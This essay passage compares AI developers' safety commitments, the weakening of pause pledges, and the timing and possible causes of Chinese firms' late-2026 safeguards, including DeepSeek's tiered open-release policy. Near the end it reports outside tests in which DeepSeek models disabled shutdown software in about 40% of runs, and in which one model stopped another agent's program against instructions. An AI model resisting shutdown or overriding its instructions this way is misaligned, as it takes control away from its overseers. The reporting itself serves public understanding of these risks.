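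A founder's worry about AI risk is clearly not enough to make a company work seriously on safety. Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his rivals, and two of xAI's other co-founders signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the 2025 statement against building superintelligence, yet Zhipu had no public plan for controlling such a system. Mistral's record is more consistent with the opinions of its leader, Arthur Mensch, who has dismissed warnings about extreme risks as "distraction tactics."

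Even the companies with safety-minded founders have retreated from their most expensive promises, and so has Meta.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training or delay release if its safety measures fall behind | February 2026: delay only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | 2023: release only models rated medium risk or lower after safeguards | April 2025: halt development at the critical level until safeguards are ready, but may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
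| Google DeepMind | 2024: put deployment or development on hold | February 2025: may do so; later in 2025: no commitment |
| Meta | 2025: stop development at the critical level and withhold models at the high level | April 2026: continue in both cases, with safeguards |

Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said in the Future of Life Institute's summary that companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. Anthropic's defence is that the danger depends on what every developer does, so stopping alone could be counterproductive. The world could end up less safe if a careful company paused and a reckless one took the lead. The defence may be sincere, but a company that simply didn't want to lose customers could make the same argument.

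In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had already said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on rivals in several countries, including China, stopping too, and none offered to stop first.

The companies weakened their promises to pause, but they kept testing. Google DeepMind's latest framework covers more kinds of danger than its first one. Testing takes some staff and computing time, while a pause could let a competitor take the market. Founding ideas therefore seem to have more influence over measures that a company can take without falling behind.

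SB 53 may also have contributed to the retreat, because once it obliged companies to follow their published frameworks, a strict promise became a legal risk. That might help explain Meta's changes in 2026, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their promises before the law took effect.

The Index's grades barely reflect the retreat. Between December and July, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-, although reviewers criticised both companies for weakening their pledges. The reviewers apparently gave more weight to the added detail.

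### Why nine companies can't settle it

The logic behind these comparisons goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who described it in 1843. If two cases are alike in every respect except one, and their outcomes differ, that difference is part of the cause. Meta and Anthropic both face commercial pressure, so this pressure alone can't explain why Anthropic does more. It could still lead both companies to do less than they otherwise would.

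The four explanations are hard to separate because no two AI companies differ in only one respect. If each explanation is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and nine companies can cover at most nine. In practice they cover fewer, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have worried founders, access to the same researchers and models near the frontier, and all are subject to American state laws. Adding all three to the comparison does little to show which of these factors matters.

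Western companies could also rank highest by chance. If six companies were ranked at random, the three Western ones would take the top three places one time in 20. Across six domains, a clean split in one wouldn't be very surprising, and in July there was none in any domain.

The companies also react to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic both made their promises conditional on their rivals' behavior, so four companies softening their pledges are not four independent observations. A few unusual companies would provide better evidence than many similar ones. The most useful would be a Chinese developer founded out of fear of a catastrophe, or a safety-minded Western developer whose models were years behind the frontier.

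## Which pressures came before the safeguards of late 2026

Comparing each company with its own past avoids some of the problems of comparing nine different companies. Between August and December 2026, six Chinese developers either added protections against severe misuse or reorganised in the name of safety. Whatever prompted these changes must have come early enough for the companies to carry them out. A developer can write a policy in a few weeks, but it has to decide before training begins whether to keep hacking manuals out of a model's training data.

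### Filters, stages and closed weights

Zhipu seems to have moved first. It released GLM-5.3 in stages, starting no later than 15 September, the last day of SemiAnalysis's count. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a limited group, watches how they use it, and widens access if nothing goes badly wrong. If the last stage is publishing the weights, the developer can't withdraw them afterward, so the earlier stages have to last long enough to reveal problems.

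ByteDance had a new data and safety department by October. Most of that department's reported work concerns data quality, which improves the product, so the department's name is weak evidence of a change in priorities.

Moonshot changed the model itself by removing hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. On an in-house test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for the comparison model. It failed twice as often but still succeeded about four times in five. Moonshot hasn't published the test, so outsiders can't tell how hard the tasks were or how much of the difference came from the filtering.

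Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed and added safeguards against weapons risks. It had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, yet the Future of Life Institute found nothing from the company on weapons risks as late as June 2026. Closing the weights evidently wasn't enough to make Alibaba deal with these risks, so something else must have changed.

Tencent launched its Hy4 model on 4 November. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data amid hacking* (2026) reports that the company filtered out material on developing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing, in which a tester breaks into a system to find its weaknesses. It kept defensive material, such as how to find and repair software flaws. The two kinds of material overlap, since an attacker also starts by finding a flaw. The filter also has a commercial cost, because security firms sell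 penetration testing and some would pay for a model that helps with it.

Tencent's safety staff found no sign that Hy4 raised the risk of hacking or made harmful biological experiments much easier, according to *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that two outside firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, also tested the model before release.

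Tencent published the weights on 20 November, together with a system card describing the model's safety tests, results and known risks. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026) notes that the release included the pretrained base model. A base model has had no training to refuse requests, so the filtering is the main protection in that version. A well-funded group could put the missing knowledge back with further training, though this takes more work than removing refusals.

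None of this did much to address loss of control. In its launch announcement for Hy4, Tencent named cybersecurity and biology as its safety priorities and also advertised the model's progress towards "Recursive Self-Improvement," meaning AI that helps build better AI. Hy4 had already improved the software that Tencent uses to train smaller models. A month after that announcement, DeepSeek put self-improvement on its list of dangers.

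### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

DeepSeek's policy is the most detailed of these measures. A 12-page summary, which the company posted on its website on 3 December 2026, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The tests measure what a model can do, what it is inclined to do, and how well the protections work, according to 凤凰网科技.

DeepSeek distributes models through its own website and API and as downloadable weights, and the policy requires a separate decision for each. 刘 explains that downloaded weights come without the company's server-side filters, so DeepSeek has to test the model in all four areas with those filters off before an open release.

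For open releases, DeepSeek sorts the model into one of three tiers in each area by comparing it with other companies' models.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models available only through controlled channels | Red-line analysis, protective measures and approval by the ethics committee |
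| L3 | At least equal to those leading models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy refers to the red-line, or intolerable-risk, categories in the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. At L2, DeepSeek must also consider a phased release.

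The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee can invite outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate a model separate from those that release it, according to ChinaTechNews, but the committee that makes the final decision includes members from the product team.

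Outsiders will see only part of this process. The model card published with each future release is supposed to name the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing. But ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for top-tier models. Readers could therefore learn that DeepSeek found the margin sufficient but not how large it was.

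### One model through the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and scores its dangerous capabilities in each area from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented, and the actual policy depends more on judgment than a table can show.

| Risk area | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 75 | 58 | L2 |
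| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 65 | 45 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 70 | 40 | L1 |

DeepSeek assigns a tier in each area, so the new model's cyber score alone triggers the strictest conditions. The model's average is 56, far below the closed model's 72.5, and a company that looked only at averages might conclude that it was too weak to worry about.

DeepSeek might still offer the model through its API, where filters can catch many harmful requests. For the open release, evaluators switch the filters off and find that the model can break into well-defended networks. They can't show a margin below the red line. The company can then pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability. If the engineers retrain the model without exploit code and its cyber score falls to 66, it will be L2 in both cyber and biology. The committee can then approve it if the red-line analysis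 and the protective measures are good enough.

The original model might have dropped a tier without any retraining if DeepSeek had waited. If a rival published weights that scored 85 in cyber three months later, DeepSeek's 82 would fall below the strongest open model. The original version would then be L1 in that area, even though it would be just as good at breaking into networks. DeepSeek has a reason to compare its models with the strongest open one, since attackers could already download the rival's model. But this rule lets the least careful open developer set the baseline for everyone who uses the same method. The policy's requirement to record cumulative risk could counter this, depending on how the committee uses it.

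The tiers DeepSeek adopted also seem unlikely to have restricted its flagship in August. Going by Concordia AI's results, V4 Pro 0813 trailed the best open models, so it would have been L1 throughout and wouldn't have needed the committee's approval. The tiers could restrict DeepSeek much more once its models lead the open ones.

### What happened beforehand

| Date in 2026 | Possible cause | Company measure |
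|---|---|---|
| June | CNAS warns about Chinese models' use in cyberattacks | |
| July | Kimi K3 comes close to the leading models | |
| 2 August | The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI begin | |
| August | Concordia AI reports that risk indices have risen severalfold | |
| By 15 September | | Zhipu begins releasing GLM-5.3 in stages |
| September | TC260 publishes Framework 3.0; the US announces an AI dialogue with China | |
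| October | | ByteDance has a data and safety department; Moonshot announces the filtered K3.1 Pro |
| 16 October | China proposes export controls on AI | |
| 27 October | Reuters reports Fangcun AI's shutdown test of a DeepSeek model | |
| 4 November | | Tencent launches Hy4 |
| November | Presidents Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | |
| 20 November | | Tencent publishes Hy4's weights and system card |
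| 26 November | Concordia AI publishes its shutdown test of another DeepSeek model | DeepSeek had commissioned the test |
| 3 December | | DeepSeek publishes its risk policy |
| Late 2026 | | Alibaba adds weapons-risk safeguards to Qwen4-Max |

The two shutdown tests are easy to confuse because their headline figures are almost the same. Fangcun AI tested V4.1-Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when told explicitly to allow shutdown. Concordia AI tested the older V4 Pro 0813 and reported 40%. Accounts that put an outside shutdown test in October are therefore consistent with those that put one in November.

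The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that the model was trying to finish its task rather than to survive. Fangcun AI reached a similar view. A business can guard against this fault by adding a sentence to its instructions, but in another test the model was told not to interfere with a second agent's program and stopped it anyway to free up memory, a failure that customers would clearly want fixed.

The Fangcun AI results appeared five weeks before DeepSeek's policy and could have influenced it. Concordia AI's assessment, published a week before the policy, is unlikely to have caused it, because DeepSeek had commissioned the assessment. Both probably came from an earlier decision inside the company.

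DeepSeek may have been testing in private for much longer. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relayed a September 2025 South China Morning Post report in which unnamed sources said the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. DeepSeek published neither the results nor the scope. This may be the same rumour that appeared on LessWrong, so the two accounts don't necessarily confirm each other. If the report is true, part of the change in 2026 was that DeepSeek became more willing to talk about such work. Chang and Hsiao also report that official caution had led companies to keep risk findings confidential. After TC260 discussed catastrophic risks at length in Framework 3.0, a company could publish on the same subjects with less fear of offending the authorities.

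### Does the policy follow European law?

The EU's AI Act applies to companies outside Europe that supply general-purpose models there. It places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk," and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless their models have systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

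The fine is unlikely to worry DeepSeek. The maximum for any company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million, roughly a thousandth of what DeepSeek reportedly raised in the autumn. Losing access to European customers would matter more, especially to Moonshot, whose API business abroad is growing.

DeepSeek's four risks closely match those in the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. The main difference is that the Code also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

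The wording is similar too. According to 每经网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), DeepSeek wrote that people commonly call these dangers "systemic" or "frontier" risks, then used "systemic," the Act's term, throughout. DeepSeek also attributes risk to a model's capabilities, inclinations, available resources and the setting in which it runs, much as the Code does.

But DeepSeek could have picked all of this up from Concordia AI, a Beijing research organisation. Concordia AI's November report on V4 Pro has "systemic risk" in its title and covers the same subjects as DeepSeek's policy, with biology and chemistry as separate areas. Like the policy, it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. Where the European list and Concordia AI's list differ, DeepSeek's matches Concordia AI's. The European AI Office had also selected Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a 2026 workshop on the qualifications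 of outside evaluators. European ideas may therefore have reached DeepSeek through Concordia AI, without pressure from any European official.

### Does the committee follow Chinese law?

China's *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, which ten official bodies issued in 2023, require organisations doing ethically sensitive research, including in AI, to set up a review committee. The committee must have at least seven members, with a chair and vice-chairs. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and a similar structure, and the committee's Chinese name uses the same official phrase for science and technology ethics.

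The membership of DeepSeek's committee matches the 2023 measures less well. The measures call for members from outside the organisation, but the press describes a committee of staff from DeepSeek's own teams that invites outsiders only when necessary. DeepSeek may have appointed an outside member without mentioning it. If it didn't, it copied the measures' minimum size but left out a rule that would have given someone independent a regular seat.

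The measures took effect in December 2023, so they can't explain why DeepSeek announced the committee three years later. A more recent push could have come from the industry ministry, which in August 2025 asked for comments on ethics rules specific to AI. Even if the committee matched the legal requirements perfectly, that wouldn't show that DeepSeek acted because of the law, since a company that wanted such a committee for its own reasons would still have been sensible to make it satisfy the regulators and avoid running two.

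### Weighing the explanations against the dates

If six companies each picked a moment at random in 2025 or 2026, all six would fall within some five-month period only about once in 500 tries. It is therefore unlikely that six founders changed their minds independently. The companies may have copied each other or American developers, but a shared pressure explains the timing more easily. The calculation counts ByteDance's new department as equal to DeepSeek's policy, which gives the department too much credit.

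Rising capability is the pressure that best fits the early measures. CNAS (2026) had concluded by June that Chinese systems could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. Moonshot had the most capable Chinese model in July, and by October it had filtered hacking material out of its next one. Tencent filtered similar material, and Reuters linked its decision to a series of AI-driven attacks around the world. As predicted, both companies first addressed the danger their models were closest to causing. DeepSeek fits less well. Its August model would have been L1 throughout, yet DeepSeek wrote the fullest policy. That policy also covered manipulation, although Concordia AI had found the August model worse at covert manipulation than its April predecessor. V4.1-Flash had come close to the leading models by October, which could have made safeguards more urgent.

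The export-control draft came too late to explain much of this. If Tencent and Moonshot removed the hacking material before their main training runs, they probably decided to do so before 16 October. DeepSeek published its policy almost seven weeks after the draft, which was enough time to write it. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would restrict the overseas deployment of some models but not foreigners' access to them through websites or APIs. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. AsiaOne also reports that preventing misuse was one of the commerce ministry's aims.

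These terms favour open releases, and so do China's leaders. *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Webster, 2026) quotes Xi Jinping's call in July to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." A developer that depends on open releases has good reason to protect that support, which a disaster involving its weights could end. DeepSeek says its policy aims to preserve the value of open source while managing the risks. That would be a sensible response to a regulator that had not yet restricted open weights but might.

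Framework 3.0 came early enough to influence DeepSeek's policy and possibly Moonshot's model. It came too late, or nearly too late, to influence the start of GLM-5.3's release, unless Zhipu had seen a draft, which is possible because Zhipu had helped write TC260's earlier requirements. If the companies had simply been following the framework, their measures should have been more alike. Under the content rules, every company had used the same question banks and pass marks, but in late 2026 one company filtered data, another staged its release and a third wrote tiers. This looks more like companies anticipating pressure in their own ways than following a common instruction.

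The talks between the United States and China probably had less influence. Axios reported in September that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and in November the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting included a call to keep AI under human control. Neither required anything of companies. The talks may have made loss of control a safer subject for Chinese companies to discuss, but Moonshot and Tencent worked on hacking instead.

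The company registry also showed new DeepSeek shareholders, including state investors, about two weeks before the policy came out. A shareholder could have made such a policy a condition of investing, but there is no public evidence that one did.

Customer pressure is harder to rule out than the public record might suggest. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) argued on 30 November that Concordia AI's results raised questions for businesses that run open models on their own computers. These businesses have to supply their own guardrails, and European ones may also have to run their own tests before using a model for a high-risk purpose. Developers that publish their test results save these customers work. That could be a commercial reason to publish, though much of the demand would come from European law.

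No contract, lost sale or customer survey is known to have prompted any of the six companies to add safeguards. Moonshot and Tencent filter out penetration testing, which makes a model less useful to some paying customers. Ordinary demand doesn't explain that choice, unless they expected to lose more business from a reputation for helping hackers. In October, a US order had already barred DeepSeek from federal civilian procurement. Companies can fear losing a foreign market even if no private customer asks for safeguards, and that fear combines commercial and government pressure.

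An embarrassing incident may have made Tencent's managers more cautious in general. In October, the company disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had searched for information on Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba. Tencent found no deliberate targeting and promised to tighten its control over agents' internet access, according to InternetUA. The incident can't easily explain the data filter, which wouldn't have stopped the agents and which Tencent had probably planned already.

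The research community explains the form of the safeguards better than their timing. Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested models from both Tencent and DeepSeek. Concordia AI gave DeepSeek an assessment, and worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory to supply categories for DeepSeek's red lines. Without these groups, the companies would have needed longer to produce comparable safeguards. But the groups were already available before the autumn, so their existence doesn't explain why several companies turned to them within a few weeks.

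American developers also set examples. 刘 compares DeepSeek's policy with OpenAI's statement of 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and with Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model from November to January. The dates are close enough that DeepSeek could have been imitating them, but it had commissioned Concordia AI's assessment before either example could have influenced it much.

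### What the companies have yet to do

Almost all of these measures are safeguards, policies or tests. A research programme would study open questions, such as how to prevent a model from resisting shutdown when it suspects a test, and would need staff and computing time over several years. None of the six companies is known to have announced a budget for such work. Tencent's system card and DeepSeek's assessment do contain research on severe risks, but outside specialists did much of the testing.

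Compliance is also untested. Two days after DeepSeek published its policy, no model was known to have gone through the new tiers. Zhipu missed its deadline under the Seoul commitments, which is a reason not to assume that DeepSeek will keep its promise. The first useful evidence will come when DeepSeek has an L2 or L3 model that rivals have not yet matched and customers want to download. If DeepSeek withholds the weights, people will be able to see what it gave up. If it publishes them, people will have to judge from the model card whether the committee found a safety margin or merely approved the release.
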